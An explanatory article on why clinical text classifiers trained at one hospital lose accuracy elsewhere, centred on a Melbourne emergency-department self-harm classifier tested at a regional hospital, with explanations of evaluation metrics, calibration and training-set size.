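# Overfitting in clinical text classifiers trained at one hospital: causes, diagnosis and remedies

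## What a clinical text classifier is and what overfitting means

A clinical text classifier is a program that takes a note from a hospital record, such as a nurse's triage entry or a discharge summary, and assigns it a label from a fixed list, like "self-harm" or "not self-harm". Researchers and health services use these programs to count cases that diagnostic codes miss, find patients for studies and pick out records for a person to check. To build most of them, people label a set of notes by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its labels agree with theirs.

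A classifier overfits when it learns patterns in its training notes that do not hold in other notes. It then scores well on the training notes and worse on new ones. The new notes may come from the hospital that supplied the training notes (the development hospital) or from a different hospital that wants to use the classifier (a receiving hospital). Many classifiers do well on new notes from the development hospital but lose accuracy at other hospitals. Failure on new notes from the development hospital and failure at a receiving hospital have different causes.

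### From a triage note to a label

Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, give an example of the hurried note a nurse types when a patient arrives at an emergency department in Melbourne. It begins "Taken 20x5mg diaz. O/A GSC 15, drowsy but tearfull" and then mentions a history of depression and several shallow cuts on the left arm, two days old. The patient has swallowed twenty 5 mg doses of diazepam, a sedative, and on arrival scores 15, the maximum, on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. The nurse has mistyped its abbreviation, GCS, as GSC.

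Before training, someone has to decide the correct label for each note. In Melbourne, trained researchers and suicide-prevention experts marked each note as self-harm, suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide without an act) or neither. Only current episodes counted, so a note that mentioned only past self-harm was labelled negative. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

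Then the text has to become numbers. The Melbourne program first tidies it, expanding "diaz" to "diazepam", correcting "tearfull" and dropping tokens that contain no letters. After that comes a classic weighting scheme, term frequency–inverse document frequency or TF-IDF:

$$\text{tfidf}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d) \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

Here tf(t,d) is the number of times term t occurs in note d, N is the number of training notes, and df(t) is the number of training notes that contain t. Software packages use slight variants of this formula. Suppose that, of 100,000 training notes, 40,000 contain "pain" and 500 contain "diazepam". With natural logarithms, one mention of "pain" gets the value log 2.5, about 0.9, and one mention of "diazepam" gets log 200, about 5.3. A term can also be a run of two or three words, such as "superficial lacs".

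The simplest classifier to put on top of these values is a linear one, logistic regression:

$$z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each x is the TF-IDF value of one term, each w is a weight that training sets, b is a baseline and p is the predicted probability of self-harm. Suppose b is −6, because self-harm is rare, and the products of weight and value are +2.5 for "diazepam", +3.0 for "superficial lacs", +1.2 for "taken" and +0.8 for "depression". Then z is 1.5 and p is 0.82. If the threshold is 0.5, the note gets the label "self-harm". Training searches for the values of w and b that bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the human labels. The Melbourne developers tried logistic regression and ended up with gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees instead of weighted terms, but the inputs are still TF-IDF values.

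Word weights take little account of context. The Melbourne classifier gave a probability of 0.99 to a note about a patient with a history of self-harm and some older cuts, although the nurse had recorded that there were no new ones. BERT-type models (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, introduced in 2018) can do better because they represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. The list for "lacerations" is therefore different after "no new" than after "multiple". Developers take a model already trained on a very large body of text and continue training it on their own labelled notes. This is called fine-tuning, and it typically adjusts around a hundred million numbers, whereas the linear model has a few thousand.

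A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can classify notes without labelled examples. The user writes an instruction (a prompt) that describes the labels, adds the note and perhaps a few worked examples, and the model generates the answer. Developers can also fine-tune such a model, which does require labelled notes.

### Scores when positives are rare

Imagine 10,000 triage notes of which 150, or 1.5%, describe self-harm. That is close to the true rate in Melbourne. A classifier produces this table:

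| | Truly self-harm | Truly not self-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: self-harm | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Classifier: not self-harm | 30 | 9,810 | 9,840 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is 99.3%, but a program that never flags anything would reach 98.5%. Precision, recall and F1 are more useful because they exclude the many easy negatives that were labeled correctly. Precision (also positive predictive value) is the share of flagged notes that are truly positive, here 120/160 = 0.75. Recall (also sensitivity) is the share of truly positive notes that the classifier flags, here 120/150 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) = 0.77. The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative notes that the classifier wrongly flags, here 40/9,850 or 0.4%.

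All of these depend on the threshold, but two summary scores don't require choosing one. ROC AUC is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and it equals the chance that a random positive note gets a higher score than a random negative one. PR AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A classifier that scores notes at random gets a ROC AUC of 0.5 and a PR AUC of about the positive rate, which is 0.015 in this example.

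McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare:

$$\text{ROC AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\text{PR AUC} = 1 - P(\text{negative}) \times \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

FPR(t) is the false-positive rate at threshold t, and the average is over the scores of the positive notes. Apart from the fixed share of negatives, the formulas differ only in that one divides by the share of all notes that score above t. In the table that share is 0.016, so dividing by it increases each false positive's effect about sixtyfold.

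ROC AUC can stay almost unchanged while precision falls sharply. Suppose the classifier has a ROC AUC of 0.994 and is moved to a hospital where 80 more of the 9,850 negative notes get high scores, perhaps because staff there use "taken" and "mg" in every other note. Even if all 80 outrank every positive note, ROC AUC falls by only 80/9,850, or 0.008, to 0.986, which still rounds to 0.99. But at the old threshold, the classifier now raises 120 true alarms and 120 false ones, so precision falls from 0.75 to 0.50. The Melbourne classifier had a smaller drop in precision, from 0.79 to 0.71, with a ROC AUC of 0.99 at both hospitals.

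Precision can also fall because fewer notes are positive, even when the classifier ranks notes as well as before. If recall stays at 0.80 and the false-positive rate at 0.4%, but only 0.5% of notes are positive, the classifier flags about 40 of 10,000 notes correctly and 40 wrongly, so precision is 0.50 again. ROC AUC does not change, and this time it shouldn't, because the ranking is the same. Anyone who compares precision or PR AUC across two hospitals therefore has to check the positive rates first.

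Researchers disagree about whether to summarise a classifier's performance with ROC AUC or PR AUC. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots can mislead when negatives far outnumber positives, and this has become standard advice. McDermott and colleagues reject it as a general rule. They prove that ROC AUC rises by the same amount whichever ranking mistake a developer corrects, while PR AUC rises more for mistakes among high-scoring notes, and they conclude that the choice should depend on how the classifier will be used, not on how rare positives are. They also show that choosing models by PR AUC can favour groups of patients in whom positives are more common. Basing the choice on use seems right, and for most classifiers in this literature it still points to PR AUC, because if staff will read the flagged notes,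 false alarms near the top of the list waste their time. Where a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, recall matters more.

Neither area measures calibration, which is whether the predicted probabilities are right. Among notes with a predicted risk of 0.2, for example, about one in five should be positive. A common check is to convert each predicted probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), and fit a logistic regression that predicts the true labels from them. Its slope is called the calibration slope. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, the predictions need no correction. If the slope is 0.5 with the same intercept, a predicted 0.9 corresponds to a true risk of 0.75 and a predicted 0.1 to a true risk of 0.25, so the predictions are too extreme. A slope below 1 is the usual sign of overfitting, because weights inflated to fit the training notes push probabilities towards 0 and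 1.

### Two gaps

A developer can measure a classifier's performance on three sets of notes. The training score comes from the notes used in training. The internal test uses notes from the development hospital that were left out of training; the Melbourne team set aside a random 20% of its notes for this. External validation applies the unchanged classifier to notes from a receiving hospital.

An internal test is reliable only if the test notes are properly separated from the training notes. Hospital records contain near-copies, because staff revise a note several times or paste from the previous one. If copies of a note appear in both sets, the classifier can score well by memorizing the training notes. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, which uses intensive-care notes from Boston, therefore groups notes by encounter, patient and caregiver before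 dividing them.

The total loss between training and use elsewhere is then the sum of two gaps:

training score − external score = (training score − internal test score) + (internal test score − external score)

The gap between the training score and the internal test score measures small-sample overfitting, the fitting of chance patterns. Text classifiers are unusually prone to it because so many terms are rare. If a training set has equal numbers of positive and negative notes, a word that is unrelated to the label and occurs in four notes has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing only in positive ones. Among 1,000 such words, about 62 will look like perfect signs of self-harm, and an unconstrained model will give them weight even though the pattern won't hold in new notes. Adding training notes shrinks the gap, as does regularisation, which constrains training.

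The gap between internal test and external validation performance, or transfer gap, also has other causes. One is hospital-specific cues, which are features of the text that predict the label at only one hospital. For example, nurses at the development hospital might paste a standard line about a safety plan into every self-harm note. That line would predict self-harm very well there but be useless at a hospital with a different template. Patients also differ between hospitals. Most self-harm may be cutting at one hospital and overdose at another, and a classifier trained on notes with few overdoses will miss some. Statisticians call both problems distribution shift, which means any difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on, whether in patients, wording, label frequency or the link between text and label.

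Even a perfect internal test gives no evidence about the transfer gap, however many notes it includes. The safety-plan line also appears in the test notes and predicts the label equally well there, so a classifier that relies on it scores well. Two classifiers might both score 0.90 internally, one by relying on the template and the other on descriptions of injuries, and then score 0.60 and 0.88 respectively at the next hospital. *Practical Considerations for Developing Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tamang, Humbert-Droz and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about cross-validation, in which developers divide the notes into random parts and test on each in turn. The training and test notes still come from one population, even in the nested form, which adds an inner round for choosing settings.

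External validation measures the transfer gap, but the gap is hard to interpret by itself. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, a language model fine-tuned on records from a sleep centre in Bern had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 0.92 on Bern records and 0.88 on discharge summaries from Boston. The model may have come to depend on risk factors being listed together in one section, as Bern's clinicians often do, or the Boston summaries may be harder for any model to label.

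A same-hospital benchmark separates these explanations. It is the score of a classifier trained on the receiving hospital's own notes and tested on other notes from there. Suppose the original classifier's PR AUC is 0.95 in training, 0.85 on the internal test and 0.75 at the receiving hospital. If a classifier trained at the receiving hospital also gets 0.75, the whole drop from 0.85 to 0.75 reflects harder notes rather than a loss in transfer. If it gets 0.83, harder notes account for 0.02 of the drop, and the other 0.08 is a loss that better methods might recover.

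The benchmark will be too low if the local classifier is trained on only a few hundred notes, because that classifier will itself overfit, and the transferred classifier will then look better than it is. The benchmark may also be too high, because a locally trained classifier can exploit the receiving hospital's own templates, which no portable classifier could have learned. It is still a much better comparison than the internal test score from another hospital.

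### Why one hospital

Researchers seldom have a real alternative to training on a single hospital's notes, despite its drawbacks. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 226 studies and found that 161 (71%) used documents from one institution and none used documents from more than one country. The review attributes much of this to limited access to notes, caused by privacy laws such as the GDPR in Europe and HIPAA in the United States, further restrictions that hospitals impose to limit their own liability, and record systems that do not work together. Removing names and other identifying details would ease the legal problem, but it is costly and complicated.

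Labels are also expensive. The Melbourne team estimated that annotating and checking 1,000 notes of a few lines each takes up to 20 person-hours. *Adverse drug event detection using natural language processing* (Murphy, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2023) cites a Spanish project that needed about a year to annotate 75 documents. A group that has paid for one hospital's labels can rarely afford a second set, and the sets are small. Among studies in the cancer review that reported the size of their training set, the median was 838 documents.

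The main way around both obstacles is to use a public dataset, and the dominant one comes from a single hospital. MIT researchers built MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers more than 50,000 admissions and over 2 million notes from 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), a companion to the fourth version, adds 331,794 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports from the same hospital. Researchers anywhere can obtain the notes after completing a short course and signing a data use agreement. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026) gives "ease of access" as the reason for using MIMIC-III, and many other groups must have chosen it for the same reason. In the systematic review *Use of unstructured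 text in prognostic clinical prediction models*, a third of the studies used a public dataset, either an earlier MIMIC version or the notes from a 2014 research competition.

MIMIC has greatly helped the field, but even if ten groups confirm a result on it, they have shown that result only for one Boston hospital. Johnson and colleagues also replaced all identifying information in the notes with three underscores, so a classifier trained on them can learn from a cue that is missing from a working hospital's notes, which contain the actual names and dates.

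Few studies test their systems on outside notes. Kayira and colleagues counted 21 of 226 that did, and Murphy and colleagues found one of 29. The transfer gap is therefore unknown for most published classifiers.

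## How much accuracy is lost at a second hospital

Rozova and colleagues trained a self-harm classifier on 319,288 triage notes that nurses at the Royal Melbourne Hospital wrote between 2012 and 2017. They fixed the probability threshold at 0.32 and changed nothing afterwards. They then tested the classifier on hand-labelled notes from both that hospital and Latrobe Regional Hospital, about 150 km outside the city. The Royal Melbourne tests used the other 79,823 notes from the training years and 329,655 notes from the next four years. The Latrobe test used 316,877 notes from 2012 to 2021.

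Latrobe serves 300,000 people spread over 42,000 square kilometres, while the Royal Melbourne serves 550,000 people in 137 square kilometres. Latrobe has no emergency mental health team. Patients at the two hospitals are about the same age, but 47% of Latrobe's arrive on their own or with help from the community, compared with 23% in Melbourne. Latrobe's triage notes are about twice as long, averaging 277 characters compared with 130.

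| | Cross-validation, Melbourne 2012–2017 | Internal test, Melbourne 2012–2017 | Later notes, Melbourne 2018–2021 | External validation, Latrobe 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR AUC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| ROC AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The classifier's PR AUC fell by 0.07 between the first column and the last, and 0.06 of that drop came with the move to Latrobe. The 0.85 comes from cross-validation, and the score on the training notes was probably higher, so the exact amount of small-sample overfitting is unknown. That hardly matters to anyone who wants to use the classifier, because it still reached 0.84 on unseen notes from its own hospital and on notes from the following four years. Its probabilities also stayed well calibrated at Latrobe, which would be unusual for a badly overfitted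 model.

The regional loss is somewhat larger than it appears in the table. Self-harm accounts for 1.7% of notes at Latrobe and 1.4% in Melbourne, so with Melbourne's recall and false-positive rate, precision at Latrobe would have been about 0.82, but it was 0.71. The published figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 0.3% of negative notes in Melbourne to about 0.5% at Latrobe. A change of that size barely affects ROC AUC.

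Latrobe had roughly 5,400 self-harm presentations in the ten years. The classifier found about 3,900 of them, missed about 1,450 and raised about 1,600 false alarms. With Melbourne's precision and recall, it would have made about 800 fewer errors, or 80 a year. Those extra errors matter to a clinician who relies on the flag for an individual patient. Rozova and colleagues mainly want to count cases for public health, where missed cases and false alarms partly cancel. The number of notes flagged divided by the true number of cases equals recall divided by precision, which is 0.73/0.71 at Latrobe, so the classifier overcounts by only about 3% over the decade.

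The errors don't cancel in every year. Rozova and colleagues split the results by quarter and found that precision at Latrobe dropped in early 2017 and stayed low until early 2019. Recall was mostly below the Melbourne test figure until mid-2015, and it fell again from the second half of 2020 onward. Low precision inflates the count and low recall reduces it, so a plot of the classifier's output could show self-harm declining during the pandemic when part of the decline came from missed cases. Precision and recall varied much less in Melbourne. Precision slipped a little in mid-2019, and recall dipped in the first half of 2020, when the pandemic began, and then stabilised.

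### Retraining on regional notes

Nearly the whole drop at Latrobe is a loss in transfer, because the regional notes are not inherently harder to classify. To get a same-hospital benchmark, Rozova and colleagues trained a classifier on Latrobe's notes from 2012 and then added a year at a time. It needed all six years up to 2017 to reach a cross-validated PR AUC of 0.85, which is as good as the original classifier's at its own hospital.

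The benchmark covers six years and the external validation covers ten, including the pandemic, so the comparison isn't perfect. But *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (Chen, Conway and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same fall to 0.78 in a study confined to 2012–2017, so the choice of years is probably not the main reason for the fall.

Rozova and colleagues put the time needed to label six years of Latrobe notes for the local classifier at 6,320 person-hours, which seems to be a slip. At their own rate of 20 hours per 1,000 notes, 6,320 hours is enough to label 316,000 notes, which is the whole ten-year set. The six years contain 171,170 notes, which would take about 3,400 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. That is still far more time than most hospitals would put into a surveillance tool.

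When Rozova and colleagues added the Latrobe notes to the original training set, the best cross-validated PR AUC was 0.81, below the 0.85 that each hospital's notes gave separately. About two thirds of the combined notes come from Melbourne, so the pooled score doesn't measure performance at Latrobe alone. But the lower score suggests that the two hospitals' notes conflict in places. For example, if "taken" is a strong sign of self-harm in one emergency department and an everyday word in the other, a single model for both has to compromise.

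### Different words or different patients

Rozova and colleagues first checked whether their text cleaning had failed on regional notes and found that it had not. Before cleaning, fewer than half of the distinct words in each test set appeared in the Melbourne reference vocabulary. After cleaning, the share was around 75% for both the later Melbourne notes and the Latrobe notes. Most of the words in the classifier's vocabulary appeared in the Latrobe notes, but nurses there used them at different rates.

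To measure that, the team compared how often each of the classifier's 1,931 selected features occurred in each quarter's notes and in the training notes. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, P and Q:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_i + Q_i)$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are the same, and the team treated values above 0.2 as a substantial shift. The later Melbourne notes stayed fairly close to the training notes until early 2020, when the divergence rose sharply. The Latrobe notes diverged considerably in all ten years. In all 40 quarters, "panadol" (a brand of paracetamol) and "etoh" (alcohol) were among the features that differed most, and "taken" and "mg" were among them in more than 30.

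Rozova and colleagues conclude that self-harm in the region is more often by overdose, and that ordinary complaints there also mention medication more often. These differences would explain both kinds of error. A classifier that learned to give cuts a lot of weight will miss some overdoses, and one that learned to treat "taken" and "mg" as signs of self-harm will raise false alarms where those words are common in ordinary complaints.

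Chen and three colleagues, all of whom also worked on the validation study, lean towards a different explanation. In their comparison, they selected the most predictive features separately at each hospital, keeping only those that passed both a chi-squared test and a ranking by a boosted-tree model, and counted how many features the hospitals had in common. They also computed the average TF-IDF vector of each hospital's notes and took the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when terms occur in the same proportions and 0 when the hospitals share no terms.

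| Phrase length | Predictive features, Melbourne | Predictive features, Latrobe | Shared | Cosine similarity of all notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 472 | 365 | 213 | 0.822 |
| Two words | 701 | 460 | 156 | 0.628 |
| Three words | 637 | 426 | 136 | 0.473 |

The hospitals use much the same words but combine them differently. Fewer than half of Melbourne's one-word features were also predictive at Latrobe, and only about a fifth of its three-word features were. The shared features are sensible ones, such as "overdose", "self harm" and "superficial cuts to". Features specific to Melbourne include "recent relationship breakdown" and "with stanley knife". Those specific to Latrobe include "biba with police" (brought in by ambulance with police) and "under section 351", a reference to the law under which police can apprehend someone in a mental health crisis. The table may overstate the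 problem a little. Its features include misspellings such as "paracetomol", so the text was probably cleaned less thoroughly than the text the classifier reads.

Chen and colleagues then grouped the self-harm notes by topic, using a method that compares meanings instead of exact words. They found 74 topics in Melbourne and 30 at Latrobe. Every Latrobe topic had a close match in Melbourne, but ten Melbourne topics, including hanging and psychosis, had none at Latrobe. Even matching topics shared few words. The researchers argue from this that the two hospitals mostly describe the same kinds of self-harm in different language.

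Neither paper settles the matter, because the annotators labelled notes as self-harm or not and didn't record the method. "More overdoses" is an inference from word counts, and longer notes also leave more room to mention drugs and doses. Some of the apparent difference in drugs may be a difference between generic and brand names. "Paracetamol" was a predictive feature in most years in Melbourne but in no year at Latrobe, where "panadol" stands out. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) reports that a successor, which uses a language model and no regional training notes, nearly eliminated the loss, with a PR AUC of 0.887 in Melbourne and 0.884 at Latrobe.

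### Results from other hospitals

Other groups have run the same kind of test on a smaller scale, and the results range from a clear loss to none. In *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI*, Fang, Nakashima and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open language model from Meta, to mark 31 heart conditions in MRI reports from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus, then ran it on reports from the clinic's Florida campus. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025) took 1,400 notes from each of two Boston hospitals, trained on one hospital and tested on the other, then swapped them. In *Bias in Danish Medical Notes*, Parviz, Agius and colleagues (2025) looked for severe infection in the notes of blood cancer patients in Denmark, always training on two hospitals and testing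 on a third. *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance* is about the drugs named in records of overdose deaths.

Four older studies are mainly of historical interest, since developers now have stronger methods. Ferraro, Ye and colleagues (2017, *The effects of natural language processing on cross-institutional portability*) exchanged hand-written rules for finding influenza symptoms between health systems in Utah and Pittsburgh. Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2021, *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*) tested a neural network from Loyola University Medical Center at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. Torres-Lopez, Rovenolt and colleagues (2022, *Development and Validation of a Model to Identify Critical Brain Injuries*) worked on head CT reports from Yale. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024, *Automating surgical procedure extraction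 for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*) fine-tuned a BERT-type model to list the procedures in heart surgeons' operative notes.

| Task | Study | Development → receiving hospital | Classifier | Score at development hospital | Score at receiving hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Rozova and colleagues, 2026 | Royal Melbourne → Latrobe | Boosted trees | PR AUC 0.84 | 0.78 |
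| Findings in heart MRI reports | Fang and colleagues, 2025 | Cleveland main campus → Florida campus | Fine-tuned large language model | Mean F1 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Comorbidities | *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* | Bern → Boston | Fine-tuned large language model | Macro-F1 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Drugs in overdose deaths | *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance* | Internal → external records | BERT-type model | Macro-F1 0.998 | 0.966 |
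| Heart failure | Sumsion and colleagues, 2025 | Massachusetts General → Beth Israel Deaconess | Logistic regression | None (both hospitals pooled: ROC AUC 0.968) | ROC AUC 0.927 |
| Heart failure | Sumsion and colleagues, 2025 | Beth Israel Deaconess → Massachusetts General | Logistic regression | None (as above) | ROC AUC 0.968 |
| Severe infection | Parviz and colleagues, 2025 | Two Danish hospitals → a third | BERT-type model with a second network for long notes | None | Balanced accuracy 78.3%, 81.2%, 83.4% |
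| *History:* influenza symptoms | Ferraro and colleagues, 2017 | Utah → Pittsburgh | Hand-written rules | F1 0.73 | 0.64 |
| *History:* influenza symptoms | Ferraro and colleagues, 2017 | Pittsburgh → Utah | Hand-written rules | F1 0.76 | 0.73 |
| *History:* opioid misuse | Afshar and colleagues, 2021 | Loyola → Rush | Neural network | Recall 0.79, specificity 0.91 | Recall 0.98, specificity 0.98 |
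| *History:* brain injuries in CT reports | Torres-Lopez and colleagues, 2022 | Yale → Massachusetts General and Wisconsin | Learned term finder plus rules | F1 0.96 | 0.93 |
| *History:* heart operations | Lee and colleagues, 2024 | Cleveland main campus → two satellite hospitals | BERT-type model | F1 0.886 | 0.924, 0.887 |

In the recent studies that tested a classifier at both its training hospital and a second hospital, the score was 0.03 to 0.07 lower at the second. This range is only a rough guide, not an average for the field, because the studies use different measures and most rows in the table have no same-hospital score for comparison.

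The influenza study found a transfer loss in one direction only. Two teams, barred from communicating with each other, each wrote rules for picking out 70 clinical findings from emergency reports at their own health system. On Pittsburgh's reports, the Utah rules had an F1 of 0.64 and the local rules 0.76. On Utah's reports, both sets had an F1 of 0.73. A second program used the extracted findings to detect influenza. At Pittsburgh, its ROC AUC was 0.954 with the local rules and 0.843 with the Utah rules.

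Ferraro and colleagues traced much of this to section headings. The Utah rules used roughly 150 variants of headings to select which parts of a report to search. They recognised none of the 15 types of heading in Pittsburgh's reports, so they skipped large stretches of relevant text. Their precision was 0.80, the same as that of the local rules, but their recall was only 0.53, compared with 0.73 for the local rules. The Pittsburgh rules searched the whole report, mostly for simple terms without the surrounding words, which made them cruder but easier to use at another hospital.

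The heart failure study also found that accuracy depended on the direction of transfer, but the reason is unclear without a benchmark. A classifier trained at Beth Israel Deaconess scored 0.968 at Massachusetts General, while one trained at Massachusetts General scored 0.927 at Beth Israel Deaconess. The number of patients doesn't explain the difference, since the Beth Israel Deaconess notes came from only 428 patients and the Massachusetts General notes from 1,398. Sumsion and colleagues suggest that clinicians at the two hospitals classify heart failure, or write up patients' histories, differently. It is equally possible that the Massachusetts General notes are easier to label.

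The opioid classifier's apparent improvement at Rush, where its ROC AUC was 0.99, may largely reflect an easier mix of patients. The developers had trained it on a sample with extra high-risk patients, but at Rush they ran it on 56,227 general admissions, most of them easy to rule out. Only 1.1% of these admissions involved opioid misuse, and precision at the initial threshold was only 0.37. Recalibrating on Rush patients raised precision to 0.72 but lowered recall from 0.98 to 0.81. The recalibration used isotonic regression, which keeps notes in essentially the same order, so the classifier didn't get any better at telling patients apart. Raising the threshold would have had about the same effect.

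### What separates the losses from the successes

How standardised the documents are doesn't fully explain how well a classifier transfers. Classifiers did well on brain CT reports and operative notes, which follow set conventions, and worse on triage notes, which don't. But heart MRI reports are also formal documents, and there the classifier lost 0.07. The two Cleveland studies are useful to compare because both tested a classifier from the main campus at smaller sites in the same health system. The operative-note classifier held up even though the smaller sites did more bypass surgery and had some surgeons who worked only there.

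A document's author may matter more than its type. At the main campus, a trainee drafts each MRI report and a staff physician edits it, and half of those physicians are cardiologists. In Florida, staff physicians, nearly all of them radiologists, dictate the reports themselves.

Little evidence shows that a shared record system helps, though it would be expected to. The success with operative notes and the failure with MRI reports both came from one health system. The best hint comes from Latrobe, where a new information system arrived around April 2019 and the vocabulary of the cleaned notes suddenly moved closer to Melbourne's. Precision recovered at about the same time, but that may be a coincidence, and recall later fell.

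Differences in how explicitly the text states the label fit the results better. Doctors in both Ohio and Florida will write "mitral regurgitation" when they see a leaking mitral valve, and the MRI classifier's F1 for that finding fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. For weak pumping of the left ventricle, which doctors can describe in many ways, it fell from 0.93 to 0.83. In the heart failure study, the three terms with the largest positive weights were "CHF", "congestive heart failure" and "with CHF", and the researchers had sampled only notes with heart-related keywords. Overdose death records are also explicit, since they name the drugs.

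Self-harm is harder because nurses often describe it without naming it. One triage nurse wrote that a patient had "taken aloe pain killers", a mistyping of "a lot of". The annotators recognised an intentional overdose, but the classifier gave it a probability of 0.0002. In the Danish study, Parviz and colleagues counted a severe infection when staff drew a blood culture and gave intravenous antimicrobials within two days, whether or not anyone wrote "infection". The size of the gap between hospitals can also depend on which negatives are in the test. Scores differed by five points between hospitals when the infected and uninfected notes had matching lengths. With ordinary uninfected notes, which are mostly shorter, scores at the three hospitals ranged from 84.1% to 84.8%.

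The successful transfers are also a little less impressive in detail. The CT classifier first finds terms such as "subdural" and "hemorrhage". That step transferred almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.99 at Massachusetts General and 0.97 in Wisconsin against 0.99 at Yale. The score for the step that matters to a user, deciding whether each injury is present, fell from 0.96 to 0.93. The operative-note scores at the satellites cover only procedures that occur in more than 5% of cases. For rarer procedures there was little accuracy to lose, since the mean F1 was about 0.30 even on the main campus.

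Finally, some of the measured losses may come from differences in how the notes were labelled. Four annotators voted on the Cleveland test reports, while a single new annotator labelled the Florida ones. F1 for fibrosis of the left ventricle fell from 0.72 to 0.06, which alone lowers the average across all findings by about 0.02. The Florida annotator marked fibrosis in only about two reports, so the model must have marked it in dozens where the annotator hadn't. The model may have been wrong, but the Cleveland annotators also often disagreed with each other about fibrosis (kappa 0.29).

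At Rush the reference label was a screening questionnaire, and patients don't always admit to misusing opioids. Afshar and colleagues had someone read the charts of the 1,081 patients whom the classifier had flagged but who had screened negative on the questionnaire. In 533 of them the reader found misuse at least probable, though that category included patients with only a past history of it. If all 533 flags count as correct, precision at the initial threshold rises from 0.37 to about 0.68.

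## Overfitting to a few hundred notes and how to measure it

The Melbourne classifier learned from 319,288 notes, so it was unlikely to pick up chance patterns. Most developers have a few hundred or a few thousand notes, and often more features than notes. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), for example, trains on 1,251 cases with 10,627 features, 10,000 of which are words and word pairs. With more features than cases, a linear model can usually reproduce any set of labels exactly, even random ones, so a perfect training score is no evidence that the model has learned anything.

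### Words that look predictive by chance

Suppose a hospital labels 200 notes, of which 20 are positive, and 5,000 words each occur in exactly three of the notes. Suppose also that none of these words has anything to do with the label. The probability that all three notes containing a given word are positive is

$$\frac{20 \times 19 \times 18}{200 \times 199 \times 198} \approx 0.00087$$

Multiplying that by 5,000 gives 4.3, so about four of the words will occur only in positive notes. One might be a misspelling of "yesterday" and another a gout drug.

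A rule that flags any note containing one of the four words would find about half of the 20 positive notes with no false alarms. In new notes, each word still appears about 1.5% of the time, whatever the label, so the rule would flag about 6% of notes, nine in ten of them wrongly, and find about 6% of the positives. About 130 other words will each occur in two positive notes and one negative one. Two thirds of the notes containing such a word are positive, compared with a tenth of all notes, so unconstrained training will give these words weight too.

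With 2,000 notes at the same rates, each of these words would occur in about 30 notes, and the chance that all 30 are positive is practically zero. The larger collection would also contain new rare words, however, so more notes reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Developers therefore usually drop the rarest words. The classifier with 10,627 features kept only terms that occur in at least three notes, a cut-off that all 5,000 words in the example would meet. Penalties on large weights also limit the overfitting.

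### How many notes are enough

*Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification*, a study from King's College London, measured how classifiers performed with different numbers of training notes. The researchers picked ten diagnoses at random from MIMIC-III, including atrial fibrillation, diabetes and urinary tract infection. For each one, they trained classifiers to predict from a discharge note whether the patient's record carried that diagnosis code. A ready-made BERT model turned each note into a list of numbers, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified the note from those numbers. Training sets ranged from 100 to 10,000 notes. At each size, the researchers drew ten random training sets, tested the resulting classifiers on 5,000 other notes and averaged the scores.

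Training on 100 to 300 notes was often not enough. With 600, all ten classifiers reached at least 95% of the accuracy they had with 10,000. Clinical projects typically label 200 to 500 notes, but the researchers recommend planning for at least 600.

That target is less demanding than it sounds. A classifier that is 80% accurate with 10,000 notes would meet it at 76%, with a fifth more errors. The ten diagnoses are also common, and even the rarest had more than 6,000 notes. By contrast, a random 600 of Melbourne's triage notes would contain about eight cases of self-harm, too few for a classifier to learn much from.

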